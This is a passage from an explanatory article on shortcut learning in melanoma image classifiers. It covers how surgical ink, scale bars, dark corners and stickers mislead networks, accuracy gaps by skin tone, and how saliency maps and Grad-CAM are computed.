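$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{inked}}(p_i - y_i) = \frac{400\times(-0.5) + 50\times 0.5}{2000} = -0.0875$$

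Because the slope is negative, training increases $w$, which reduces the loss. If ink is the only feature available, $w$ keeps rising until inked images score 0.89, the share of them that are melanomas (400 of 450). Images without ink end up scoring 0.39, and the loss falls to 0.596. The formula contains only scores and labels, so a ring of ink and a blue-white veil would get the same weight if they appeared in the same numbers of melanoma and non-melanoma images.

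### What ink does to one score

A feature's strength as evidence of melanoma is its likelihood ratio, the share of melanomas with the feature divided by the share of nevi with it. For ink in this archive, the ratio is 0.40/0.05, or 8.

Suppose that, within each diagnosis, ink is independent of how the lesion looks, so that doctors ink subtle melanomas as often as obvious ones. The correct way to combine the ink with the lesion's own features is then to multiply the odds by 8. Take a nevus that would score 0.15 on its own features:

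$$\frac{0.15}{0.85}\times 8 = 1.41, \qquad \frac{1.41}{1+1.41} \approx 0.59$$

With a threshold of 0.5, the ink makes the classifier label a harmless mole as melanoma. A neural network can easily make this error because its final layer adds up weighted inputs, and adding 2.08 (the natural logarithm of 8) to the melanoma sum multiplies the predicted odds of melanoma by 8.

The absence of ink lowers the score. Its likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.95, or 0.63, so the same nevus without ink scores 0.10. A melanoma that would score 0.55 on its own features falls to 0.44, and the classifier misses it because the image has no ink.

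If doctors mostly ink the obvious melanomas, the lesion's appearance already provides some of the information that the ink does, so the correct multiplier is smaller than 8.

The multiplier makes the scores more accurate in the archive but less accurate at a clinic that inks half of all lesions, regardless of how they look. The table shows how well the rule "ink means melanoma" would do in each place.

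| | Archive | Clinic that inks half of all lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 40% | 50% |
| Specificity | 95% | 50% |
| Likelihood ratio | 8 | 1 |
| AUC | 0.675 | 0.5 |

At the new clinic, ink doesn't help distinguish melanomas from nevi. But the classifier's weights haven't changed, so it still multiplies the odds of melanoma by 8 for the half of nevi that have ink and lowers the scores of the half of melanomas that don't.

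### Why the usual test doesn't reveal this

Developers usually shuffle an archive, train on most of it and test on the rest. If they set aside a fifth of the invented archive, the test set will contain about 200 melanomas, 80 with ink, and 200 nevi, 10 with ink. The likelihood ratio is still 8, so a classifier that uses ink will score higher on this test than an otherwise identical one that ignores it. Training already favors the shortcut, and a developer who then keeps the highest-scoring of several networks may select for it again.

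Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but no better than guessing when position no longer indicated the shape, because it had learned the positions. A test with the original layout cannot distinguish this network from one that recognises shapes. The network was not convolutional, and they note that a convolutional design would have prevented this shortcut. A convolutional network could still learn a shortcut based on ink, since its filters can detect ink anywhere in the image.

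In the review by Daneshjou and colleagues, 57 studies developed a new algorithm, and only 14 of those tested it on photographs from another source.

### Why training picks up easy marks early

Ink and pigment patterns may both predict melanoma, but a network may learn one faster than the other. Suppose a feature of strength $x$ contributes $wx$ to the sum behind the melanoma score. One training step changes the weight by $\eta(y-p)x$, where $\eta$ is a small fixed step size, so the contribution changes by $\eta(y-p)x^2$. The edge filter from the first section gave 540 where brightness jumped by 180. At a faint pigment line with a jump of 20, it would give 60. If each edge had its own weight, the strong edge's contribution would change 81 times as much in the first step, because its signal is 9 times as large and the change depends on the square. Real networks rescale values between layers,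 so the actual difference is probably smaller, but they still learn a strong, consistent signal faster at first.

An early shortcut can also slow the learning of other features, because the size of each training step depends on the remaining error, $y-p$. An inked melanoma with a score of 0.5 has an error of 0.5. Once ink has raised the score to 0.89, the error is only 0.11, and the image has about a fifth of its earlier influence on the weights for pigment patterns. Geirhos and colleagues argue more generally that cross-entropy encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. They add that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, also favours simple solutions, and that the network's design and training data affect which solutions are easy.

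Researchers later called this tendency simplicity bias. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained networks on images that joined a handwritten 0 to a car or a handwritten 1 to a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class. When they then swapped the digits between images at random, the networks did no better than guessing. Swapping the vehicles made almost no difference, so the networks had ignored them. The researchers suspect that the same happens in ordinary data but did not show it. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports networks that do use the vehicle half, so the result is not inevitable.

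The digits also predicted the label perfectly, whereas ink in the invented archive appears on only 40% of melanomas, so a melanoma classifier cannot get a high AUC from ink alone. It may still give ink more weight than the data justify. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) tested for this kind of over-reliance in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* by separately varying how well a feature predicts the label and how easy it is to extract. Their images contained a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the class. When the circle was four times as large as the square, a standard image network relied on the circle's colour more than the best possible classifier would, even when that colour was the less reliable clue. In experiments with simpler data, this over-reliance grew with the number of layers. A melanoma classifier could similarly rely too heavily on a long ruler next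 to a small lesion.

A mark's contrast matters as well as its size. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) added a misleading pixel to images of handwritten digits and compared stochastic gradient descent with Muon, a newer training method that learns features at more even rates. Stochastic gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, and Muon did better when it was bright. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that one simple two-layer network learns an easy spurious feature first, but the proof does not cover networks with dozens of layers trained on real skin images.

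More data may help, but only up to a point. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the data. A rule costs a fixed number of bits to write down, plus some bits for every image it predicts imperfectly:

$$\text{cost} = \text{length of rule} + N \times \text{excess bits per image}$$

Suppose a rule based on ink needs 100 bits plus 0.3 per image, and one based on pigment needs 2,100 bits plus 0.1 per image. The ink rule needs fewer bits below 10,000 images, and the pigment rule needs fewer above that. A more complicated rule that recognises each clinic and uses its habits might need 12,100 bits plus 0.05 per image, which is the lowest total of the three above 200,000 images. Marty and colleagues report that real networks followed the predicted order of solutions on coloured digits with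 hidden watermarks. If the theory is right, training on a very large archive could remove crude shortcuts and still produce subtle ones that are harder to notice. The theory also understates how long ink can persist, because a network can use ink and pigment together. If that combination predicts best, more data from the same clinics will not stop the network from using ink.

### Classifying photographs without the lesion

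In 2019, Bissoto and colleagues measured how much information about the diagnosis an archive contains outside the lesions. Using 2,594 dermoscopic images from ISIC, they first blacked out each lesion but left its outline, then covered it with a black rectangle, and finally enlarged the rectangle to at least 250 × 250 pixels, hiding about 70% of the 299 × 299 image. At each stage, they trained and tested new networks on the altered images. They also trained networks on ISIC images and tested them on 872 images from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection.

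In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) repeated the experiment with the background removed too. They replaced everything outside the lesion with the average of all the training images, so that every picture had the same background. The table gives the average AUC over ten runs.

| What the network received | ISIC | Trained on ISIC, tested on the Atlas | ISIC with identical backgrounds |
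|---|---|---|---|
| Whole lesion | 0.863 | 0.835 | 0.815 |
| Outline of the lesion only | 0.773 | 0.723 | 0.727 |
| Rectangle over the lesion | 0.771 | 0.713 | 0.670 |
| Large rectangle | 0.711 | 0.715 | 0.598 |

A network given images with the lesion hidden still ranked a melanoma above a benign lesion about 71% of the time. With completely black images, the AUC was 0.5, no better than chance, so the result did not come from a fault in the test.

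The size and position of the rectangle covering the lesion also contribute to this performance. When every image had the same background, little else differed between them, and the AUC was still 0.670. Melanomas tend to be larger than moles, so a larger rectangle is real evidence of melanoma, although clinics don't photograph lesions at a standard magnification. Even the large rectangle had to be expanded to cover the biggest lesions, so its size varied too. Restoring the real background added about 0.10 to the AUC with the ordinary rectangle and 0.11 with the large one. These differences are a better estimate of what the surroundings contribute than the headline figure of 0.711.

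The experiment shows that the archive contains useful information outside the lesion, but a network given the whole image may not use it. Networks trained on whole images lost about 0.05 when the researchers removed the background (first row of the table), which is some evidence that they do. Part of that loss could have a different cause, such as damage to the lesion's border when the researchers cut the lesion out of the image. The experiment also cannot show whether a particular network responds to ink.

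The 2019 paper also points out that its networks did better on images without the lesion than 157 German dermatologists had done on images with it in another study, where they achieved an AUC of 0.67. This comparison means little, because the dermatologists judged a different set of 100 images.

To find the source of the extra information, Bissoto and colleagues in 2020 checked every image by hand for seven artefacts: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and stickers. Networks could detect all seven easily, with AUCs from 0.85 to 0.98 on whole ISIC images, but each artefact correlated only modestly with malignancy. *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* cites an earlier study that found a strong correlation for black frames and rulers, so the strength of the correlation may depend on the image set.

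Several weak associations can combine into a strong one. Five independent features with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would have a combined ratio of 7.6, almost as high as the ratio for ink in the invented archive. Bissoto and colleagues considered this possible but thought it more likely that the networks had found subtle differences in equipment or procedure that people cannot see. If they are right, a list of visible artefacts will miss some of the most important shortcuts.

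### When context counts as evidence

Some information from outside the lesion is medically relevant. Dermatologists consider the patient's age and sex, where the lesion is on the body, and whether it has grown, itched or bled. They also compare it with the patient's other moles, because one that looks unlike the rest is more likely to be melanoma. A classifier that estimates age from wrinkled skin, or body site from the shape of an ear, may be using evidence that a doctor would also use.

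Age is good evidence because melanoma becomes more common with age everywhere, but an archive can exaggerate its importance. Suppose the melanomas come from a cancer centre and the nevi from a study of young adults, so that being over 60 has a likelihood ratio of 4 in the archive but only 1.5 in an ordinary clinic. For a patient over 60 whose nevus would otherwise score 0.15, the classifier gives age too much weight and returns 0.41 instead of 0.21. Sun-damaged skin presents a similar problem. Sun exposure does raise the risk of melanoma, but the strength of the association in an archive also depends on which patients the clinics photographed.

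Researchers disagree about which parts of an image count as legitimate evidence. In 2019, Bissoto and colleagues thought the edges of the images were unlikely to contain meaningful information, because the standard diagnostic checklists don't use them. This argument is weak, since the same paper lists age and body site as things dermatologists consider, and surrounding skin can reveal something about both. By 2020, Bissoto, Valle and Avila were warning that removing the background could discard legitimate evidence. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended solution to a task is "in the eye of the beholder".

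Ink is hard to dismiss as irrelevant because it can reflect a doctor's judgement, which is often correct. Using the ink may be reasonable if a clinic only wants the most accurate prediction for lesions its own doctors have already examined and marked. But if a doctor inks a worrying mole and then uses the classifier for a second opinion, the ink will raise the score. The doctor may take the higher score as independent confirmation, although it partly reflects their own suspicion.

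## Which artefacts have been shown to change predictions

Claims that an artefact misleads melanoma classifiers vary in quality. Some come from a developer's remark that a classifier seemed to react to something. Others come from correlations, where researchers count how often an artefact accompanies each diagnosis or compare accuracy on images with and without it. Those images show different lesions, so the artefact may not have caused the difference. A paired test avoids this problem by comparing a classifier's output for the same lesion with and without the artefact. Researchers have run paired tests for surgical ink, scale bars, dark corners and coloured patches. The evidence for hair is weaker, and the well-known story about rulers began as a remark.

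### Surgical ink

Winkler and colleagues ran the best-known paired test in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019). They used a convolutional network already approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images. They photographed 107 nevi, drew on the surrounding skin with a violet surgical marker, and photographed the same nevi again. For 23 melanomas, they added the markings digitally. They also cropped the images by hand to leave little except the lesion.

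| Images | Nevi called malignant | Specificity | Melanomas called malignant | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 17 of 107 | 84.1% | 22 of 23 (95.7%) | 0.969 |
| With ink | 58 of 107 | 45.8% | 23 of 23 (100%) | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 3 of 107 | 97.2% | 23 of 23 (100%) | 0.993 |

Ink added 41 false alarms among 107 harmless moles, far more than chance would explain (p < 0.001). The second photograph of a mole may also have differed slightly in angle or in how hard the dermatoscope pressed on the skin, but such differences should lower about as many scores as they raise.

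The AUC fell much less than the specificity. Among the 2,461 possible pairs of one nevus and one melanoma (107 nevi × 23 melanomas), the classifier scored the nevus higher in about 76 without ink and about 192 with it. So it still ranked most pairs correctly, but ink pushed the scores of many nevi over the threshold. A clinic that inked every lesion could partly compensate by raising the threshold. This wouldn't work at a clinic that inks only some lesions, because a threshold high enough for the inked nevi could miss melanomas without ink.

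Cropping did more than undo the effect of the ink. The cropped images produced 3 false alarms, compared with 17 for the original images without ink, so something else about the uncropped images must have raised the scores of some nevi. It could have been the surrounding skin, another artefact, or the lesion's smaller size in the frame before cropping. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

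The study provides little evidence about how ink affects the detection of melanomas. The classifier had missed only one of the 23 without ink, so ink could hardly have improved detection, and the markings on the melanomas were digital. Nobody had biopsied the nevi, so a few of them could in principle have been melanomas. That would change the specificities but not the main result, because drawing next to a mole doesn't change its diagnosis.

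The cause is also uncertain. Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink was more common on the melanomas in the training images, the mechanism described in the previous section, but they infer this from the classifier's behaviour. To confirm it, someone would have to count the inked images in the training set, or train two networks on the same photographs with and without the ink and compare them.

The result is also limited to one product as it existed in 2018. A later study by the same group used a commercial classifier trained on more than 150,000 images, but it tested scale bars rather than ink. It therefore doesn't show whether additional training had reduced the effect of ink.

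### Rulers and scale bars

The claim that Esteva and colleagues' skin cancer classifier learned to treat rulers as a sign of cancer is probably the most widely repeated example of a shortcut in medical AI. Roberto Novoa, a Stanford dermatologist who worked on the classifier, said in Dermatology Times' *The artificial brain as doctor* that if an image contains a ruler, the algorithm is "more likely to call it cancer", because images with rulers in the team's dataset were more often malignant. He gave this as a small example of how bias in a dataset can affect a classifier.

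The other source that later papers usually cite is *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions*, a short commentary from the Stanford group (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018). Neither source reports how many images contained rulers, how much more often those images were malignant, or how much a ruler changed a score, and neither describes a paired test.

Without one, the observation is ambiguous. Suppose 200 images contain a ruler and 120 of those show cancer, while 800 images have no ruler and 160 of those show cancer. Now take a classifier that ignores rulers completely, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%:

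$$\text{ruler: } \frac{0.9\times120 + 0.2\times80}{200} = 62\%, \qquad \text{no ruler: } \frac{0.9\times160 + 0.2\times640}{800} = 34\%$$

This classifier labels images with rulers malignant almost twice as often as images without them, because a larger share of them are malignant. The Stanford network may well have used rulers, since training rewards doing so, but the pattern Novoa described would also appear if the network had ignored them.

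Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) provide better evidence in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*. A scale bar is a row of tick marks that shows the size of a lesion in a dermoscopic image, and each manufacturer has its own design. The researchers digitally added each of six designs to images of 107 nevi and 23 melanomas, giving 910 images including the originals. They scored all 910 with Moleanalyzer-pro, a classifier sold in Europe.

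Without a scale bar, the classifier had a sensitivity of 87.0%, a specificity of 87.9% and an AUC of 0.953. Four of the six scale bar designs reduced the specificity to between 43.9% and 0%. The number of nevi misclassified as malignant rose from 13 to at least 60 with these designs, and to all 107 with the worst one. The other two designs had no significant effect on specificity.

No design changed sensitivity significantly, and it stayed between 87% and 95.7%. If that range covers all six designs, the classifier called every nevus malignant under the worst one but still called at least one melanoma benign. Two designs also significantly reduced the AUC, to 0.520 and 0.848. An AUC of 0.520 is barely better than guessing, and changing the classification threshold could not fix this.

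A clinic that tested a classifier with only one of the two harmless scale bar designs would wrongly conclude that the other four were safe too. A person would call all six designs rulers, but a network may respond to the thickness of the lines, their colour, or their position in the frame.

A paired test also can't show why a scale bar raises the score. The classifier may have learned to associate certain bars with melanoma. Or some bar designs may have been rare or absent in its training images, and the network may respond unpredictably to unfamiliar patterns. Only the learned association is a shortcut as defined here. Both would cause the same false alarms, but they need different remedies, because removing an association from the training data doesn't help if the data never contained the bar.

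Winkler and colleagues recommend keeping scale bars out of images that a classifier will analyse, unless its developer has specifically guarded against their effect. Their results make Novoa's account more plausible but don't confirm it. The Stanford network was a different classifier, and a ruler lying on the skin in an ordinary photograph looks very different from a thin digital scale at the edge of a dermoscopic image.

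### Dark corners

A dermatoscope has a round lens, so a rectangular photograph taken through it may have black corners or a black ring around the whole view. The amount of black depends on the device, the camera and the zoom. Sies, Winkler and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of these dark areas in *Dark corner artefact and diagnostic performance of a market-approved neural network for skin cancer classification*. They took images of 233 lesions (60 malignant and 173 benign) without dark corners, made three more versions of each image, with small, medium and large dark borders, and scored all 932 images with Moleanalyzer-pro.

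The small and medium borders made little difference. The large border reduced specificity from 96.5% to 87.9%, raising the number of false alarms from 6 to 21. Sensitivity rose from 90.0% to 96.7% (from 54 to 58 of the 60 malignant lesions), though this change could be due to chance. The AUC stayed at 0.96.

This combination suggests that the border generally raised scores without much affecting their order. For example, if a border adds the same amount to the network's melanoma sum for every image, each lesion keeps its rank and the AUC can't change, but more melanomas and more other lesions exceed the threshold. A developer who reported only the AUC would therefore miss the problem, even though a clinic with a fixed threshold would have more than three times as many false alarms.

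Dark corners also had a much smaller effect than ink or the worst scale bars. They are common in dermoscopic archives and appear with both diagnoses, so the classifier may have learned to give them little weight. A large border hides some of the surrounding skin, so part of the change could come from the missing skin instead of the black pixels.

### Hair

Hair is harder to study than ink because it often lies across the lesion. Bissoto, Valle and Avila found a modest correlation between hair and malignancy, but this does not show whether any network uses hair to make predictions.

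*Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review of dermoscopy research, reports that artefacts affected the algorithms in the 2019 ISIC competition differently depending on the diagnosis. It also reports that the best algorithm's balanced accuracy fell from 82.0% on images similar to its training set to 58.8% on a set designed to reflect the variety of clinical practice. The second set included diagnoses that were absent from the training data and especially difficult for the algorithms, so the drop can't be attributed to hair or any other artefact.

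One way to test whether hair affects a prediction is to photograph a mole before and after trimming the hair over it. But the melanoma score may change either because the network had learned to use hair or because it can now detect pigment that the hair was covering. Digital removal has a similar problem, because the software has to estimate the pixels underneath the hair and can erase thin pigmented streaks that look like hairs but are signs of melanoma. A cleaner test would add hair only to the skin around the lesion, leaving every pixel of the lesion unchanged. If the score still changed, the network would have to be responding to the hair itself.

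Hair also varies with age, sex and body site, so even after a clean paired test there would be some disagreement about whether the classifier was wrong to respond to hair.

### Coloured patches on benign images

Some photographs in the ISIC archive show round or oval coloured patches next to the lesion. *Interpretations Are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2020) reported that about half of the benign images in its ISIC dataset had such patches and none of the malignant images did. This imbalance can arise without anyone judging individual lesions. For instance, if one research project put coloured stickers next to children's moles, nearly every photograph with a sticker would show a benign mole, because melanoma is very rare in children.

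A mark that never appears with melanoma affects training differently from ink. In the invented archive of the previous section, 50 nevi had ink, so the weight on ink stopped rising once inked images scored 0.89. No melanoma has a patch, so every label $y_i$ among the patched images is 0, and the slope of the loss for the patch weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{patched}}(p_i - 0) > 0$$

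The slope is positive whatever the scores are, so each training step lowers the weight. The steps get smaller as the scores approach zero, but the data contain no counterexample to stop this. Suppose the weight is −4 when training ends. A patch then multiplies the odds of melanoma by $e^{-4}$, or 0.018. A melanoma that would score 0.90 without the patch has odds of 9. The patch lowers the odds to 0.16 and the score to 0.14, so a clinic using a threshold of 0.5 would miss the melanoma.

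The usual test would reward this classifier. Suppose its AUC on images without patches is 0.86, and that it ranks every patched nevus below every melanoma. If half of the benign test images have patches, the overall AUC is

$$0.5\times1 + 0.5\times0.86 = 0.93$$

Seven points of that result come from recognising stickers. A developer could discover this by calculating the AUC again without the patched images.

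In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) tested whether a network learns this shortcut. They trained VGG16, a standard convolutional network, on ISIC images in which only benign lesions had patches. They then removed the patches from benign test images, using software that fills the gap with plausible skin, and added patches to malignant ones.

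The classifier's predictions for the benign images depended partly on the patches. When the researchers added patches to malignant images, the classifier misdiagnosed significantly more of them as benign. This is stronger evidence about the cause than the ink experiment provides, because the training images were public and the researchers knew that patches appeared only on benign lesions. However, they trained the network themselves, so the result doesn't show that any product has the same fault.

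Few clinics will put a coloured sticker next to a suspicious lesion, so this shortcut poses limited practical danger. It matters more because it shows that other features of benign collections could have the same effect. For example, if an archive's nevi came mainly from one screening programme, a network could learn to associate that programme's camera or lighting with benign lesions, and a clinic that bought the same camera would have no reason to suspect a problem. The section on removing a known shortcut covers several training methods that try to stop a network from using the stickers.

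### Why the direction of the error matters

Ink and most of the scale bars caused false alarms. A false alarm can lead to an unnecessary biopsy, a scar and weeks of worry, and a clinic that gets too many will start to ignore the classifier. But a doctor usually examines the lesion next, and if a biopsy follows, the pathologist finds a harmless mole. The clinic therefore has a record of its false alarms and can notice that many came from images with ink.

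A patch in the image lowers the score that a classifier gives a melanoma. If the patient is sent home because of the low score, nobody takes a biopsy, and the error may stay hidden until the cancer has grown. The clinic therefore has no list of missed melanomas to search for a common feature.

Overall accuracy can improve even when patches cause a classifier to miss melanomas. Suppose a clinic photographs 1,000 lesions, of which 20 are melanomas and 980 are nevi, with a patch on half of each. The classifier has a specificity of 84.1% without patches, and a patch prevents every false alarm but also makes the classifier miss 3 of the 10 patched melanomas. Without patches, about 78 of the 490 patched nevi would have been false alarms. The patches therefore correct 78 answers and make 3 correct answers wrong, so accuracy rises by 7.5 percentage points while three people with melanoma are told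 that they are fine. Ink on half of the lesions would instead add about 188 false alarms, based on the specificities from the ink experiment, and a clinic would notice that many.

Shortcuts that raise scores can also cause missed melanomas indirectly. The absence of ink can lower a melanoma's score, as described in the previous section. Staff may also respond to many false alarms by raising the threshold, which lowers sensitivity for all lesions without ink.

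### Accuracy gaps by skin tone

Accuracy also varies with the patient's skin colour. People often cite these gaps as evidence that a classifier has learned a shortcut, although skin colour isn't an artefact. The most important study, *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022), introduced Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a set of 656 clinical photographs of lesions that Stanford clinics biopsied between 2010 and 2020.

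The researchers compared patients with Fitzpatrick skin types I and II (light skin) to those with types V and VI (dark skin). For each lesion on dark skin, they looked for one on light skin with the same diagnosis, or a similar one if no exact match existed, in a patient of the same sex and similar age, photographed within the same three-year period. The light group had 49 malignant and 159 benign lesions, and the dark group had 48 and 159. The malignant lesions included all kinds of skin cancer, so the results are not specific to melanoma.

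The three classifiers tested were ModelDerm, trained mostly on clinical photographs of white and Asian patients; DeepDerm, a reconstruction of the network of Esteva and colleagues; and a third network trained only on the dermoscopic images in HAM10000. The table lists their AUCs.

| Classifier | Its original test set | All of DDI | Light skin (I–II) | Dark skin (V–VI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
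| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| HAM10000 network | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

All three did worse on dark skin, where DeepDerm was no better than guessing. The gaps in sensitivity were larger. ModelDerm's sensitivity was 41% on light skin and 12% on dark skin. DeepDerm's was 69% and 23%, which means it missed about 15 of the 49 cancers on light skin and 37 of the 48 on dark skin. The HAM10000 network called most lesions benign on all skin tones, because the threshold that suited its original test set was far too high for these photographs.

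All three classifiers also did worse on light skin than in their original tests, so skin tone can explain only part of the decline. DDI contains many uncommon diseases, and benign lesions that looked worrying enough for a doctor to biopsy. With the uncommon diseases removed, the AUCs rose to 0.74, 0.64 and 0.71, still well below the original results. *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou, Voldrahalli and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, reports that ModelDerm's gap between skin tones disappeared for common diseases, with an AUC of 0.68 on light skin and 0.70 on dark skin. The gaps for the other two classifiers remained.

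#### What could cause a gap

Skin tone could become a shortcut, but a simple penalty for dark skin may not fully explain the results in DDI. Melanoma is more common in people with light skin, so a network might learn to subtract the same amount from the score of every lesion on dark skin. Sensitivity on dark skin would then be lower, as it was for two classifiers in DDI. The AUC within that group would stay the same, because the order of the lesions wouldn't change. However, all three classifiers had lower AUCs on dark skin. If these differences are real, the networks were also worse at telling cancers from harmless lesions on dark skin.

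A lack of training images showing cancer on dark skin is a more likely explanation for much of the gap. DeepDerm and the HAM10000 network had been trained mostly on images of white patients. When Daneshjou and colleagues trained both networks further on DDI images, the gap closed. DeepDerm then reached an AUC of 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, and the HAM10000 network reached 0.74 and 0.77. This result fits the explanation but doesn't rule out a shortcut, because training on balanced data would also weaken a shortcut.

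Photographs of dark skin may also be harder to judge. Three dermatologists rated the same images without examining the patients, and they too found fewer of the cancers on dark skin. Among common diseases, their sensitivity was 93% on light skin and 62% on dark skin. Cameras may record the colours of dark skin less faithfully, and redness is difficult to capture in such photographs. If dermatologists label training images by eye and overlook cancers on dark skin, the network learns to repeat their mistakes, even if it doesn't rely on any irrelevant clue.

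Each group had fewer than 50 cancers, so chance is another concern. In the 2021 version of the study, the 95% intervals for DeepDerm's AUC overlap considerably, at 0.50 to 0.71 on light skin and 0.41 to 0.58 on dark skin. But the differences in sensitivity for ModelDerm and DeepDerm are much too large to be due to chance alone.

#### Disease or skin tone

Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, argue that unfamiliar diseases reduce accuracy more than skin tone does. They trained a simple classifier on the features from each of four networks, keeping the networks' weights fixed. One network had been trained on the cancer images in HAM10000 and the 2019 ISIC set. Its balanced accuracy was 0.62 on images of that kind but 0.21 on a collection of mostly non-cancerous conditions, such as inflammation and infection. On DDI, the difference between the best and worst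 skin-tone groups ranged from 0.10 to 0.18 across the four networks. The cancer network did worst on the lightest skin, while a general-purpose network did worst on the darkest.

The large effect of unfamiliar diseases is convincing, but the comparison with skin tone is less so. Guessing would score about 0.14 on the disease test, which had seven categories, and 0.5 on the DDI test, which had two. A difference of 0.14 therefore covers much more of the range between guessing and a perfect score on DDI. The skin-tone figures are also very noisy. The gap between the best and worst of three groups can't be negative, and with only 55 to 77 test images per group, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 0.11. The results are therefore compatible with either no effect of skin tone or a substantial one. Kunwor and colleagues acknowledge that their skin-tone test was too small to support strong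 claims about the direction of an effect.

Other evidence still suggests that the problem is real. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a systematic review of 18 studies, found that accuracy tended to be higher on lighter skin. But the kind of error may differ between classifiers. DeepDerm and ModelDerm had missed cancers. In *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, Weir, Li and colleagues (2025) used an open-source melanoma classifier to score dermoscopic images of 587 benign lesions. The average score was higher on some of the darkest skin, which would mean more false alarms there. Because all the lesions were benign, the study can't show whether this classifier would also miss melanomas.

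The Fitzpatrick scale describes how easily skin burns and tans, and people of the same type can have quite different skin colours. Weir and colleagues also found that their classifier's scores differed more clearly between groups on the Monk scale, which matches skin to ten colour swatches. Studies that use Fitzpatrick types may therefore underestimate some gaps between skin-tone groups.

Measuring skin colour from the photographs is also unreliable. The researchers measured patients' skin with a colorimeter held against it and compared the readings with the colours in the dermoscopic images. Agreement was between 0.00 and 0.19 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the colours in the images changed with the type of lighting. A network has only the photograph, so an apparent response to skin tone could partly be a response to the lighting.

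A paired test of skin colour would need two images of the same lesion on skin of different colours. Nobody can photograph such a pair, but researchers can generate one by computer. The section on counterfactual images gives the results of varying colour balance and skin texture in this way.

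## Heat maps: how they are made, what they miss and whether they help doctors

A paired test can only check an artefact that somebody already suspects. A heat map marks the parts of a photograph that most influenced the score, so a developer might notice a bright spot on a sticker without having suspected stickers. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which Grad-CAM, one kind of heat map, was among the two most common explanation techniques in dermatology.

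### The plain gradient map

The simplest heat map shows how much the melanoma score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, calculate it in four steps:

1. Run the photograph through the network and record $S$, the melanoma sum before the last step turns it into a probability.
2. Work backwards through the layers to find the slope of $S$ with respect to every input number. Training uses the same procedure to find the slopes for the weights.
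3. Each pixel now has three slopes, for red, green and blue. Keep the largest and ignore its sign.
4. Display the results as brightness.

In symbols, the value of the map at row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$M_{ij} = \max_c \left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ijc}}\right|$$

where $c$ runs over the three colours. If a pixel's slopes are 0.02 for red, −0.05 for green and 0.01 for blue, its value is 0.05. The minus sign is gone, so the map doesn't show whether a bright pixel counts for melanoma or against it.

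A slope also describes only small changes. Suppose the network adds $\min(1, 2x)$ to the melanoma sum, where $x$ is the strength of the ink, from 0 to 1. At $x = 0.9$ the contribution is at its maximum of 1, so a little more or less ink makes no difference and the slope is 0. The ink is therefore dark on the map, although removing it would lower the sum by 1.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reviews several methods, including integrated gradients, which deals with this problem. Integrated gradients averages the slope along a path from a baseline image to the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. If the baseline has no ink, the slope is 2 for the first 56% of the path and 0 for the rest. The average is 1.11, and multiplying it by the difference in ink, 0.9, gives the correct contribution of 1.

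But the choice of baseline creates a new problem. Researchers typically use an image of zeros, which is black if zero stands for black. A pixel that is already black then matches the baseline, so its value is zero regardless of how the network uses it. Such a map could never highlight a black corner, even though large dark borders more than tripled the false alarms of a commercial classifier.

### Grad-CAM

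Gradient maps tend to look like scattered dots. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, get smoother maps by working with the feature maps of the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Grad-CAM first gives each feature map $A^k$ (one filter's grid of results) a weight, the average slope of the melanoma sum over the map's $Z$ positions:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

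It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative results to zero:

$$L_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

An invented network has three feature maps of four positions each. The first responds to dark pigment, the second to ink and the third to a regular pattern typical of nevi. For the ink map, the slopes at the four positions are 1.0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, so its weight is their average, 0.6. The same calculation gives 0.2 for the pigment map and −0.4 for the regular-pattern map.

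| Position | Pigment (0.2) | Ink (0.6) | Regular pattern (−0.4) | Weighted sum | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left: lesion | 4 | 0 | 3 | −0.4 | 0 |
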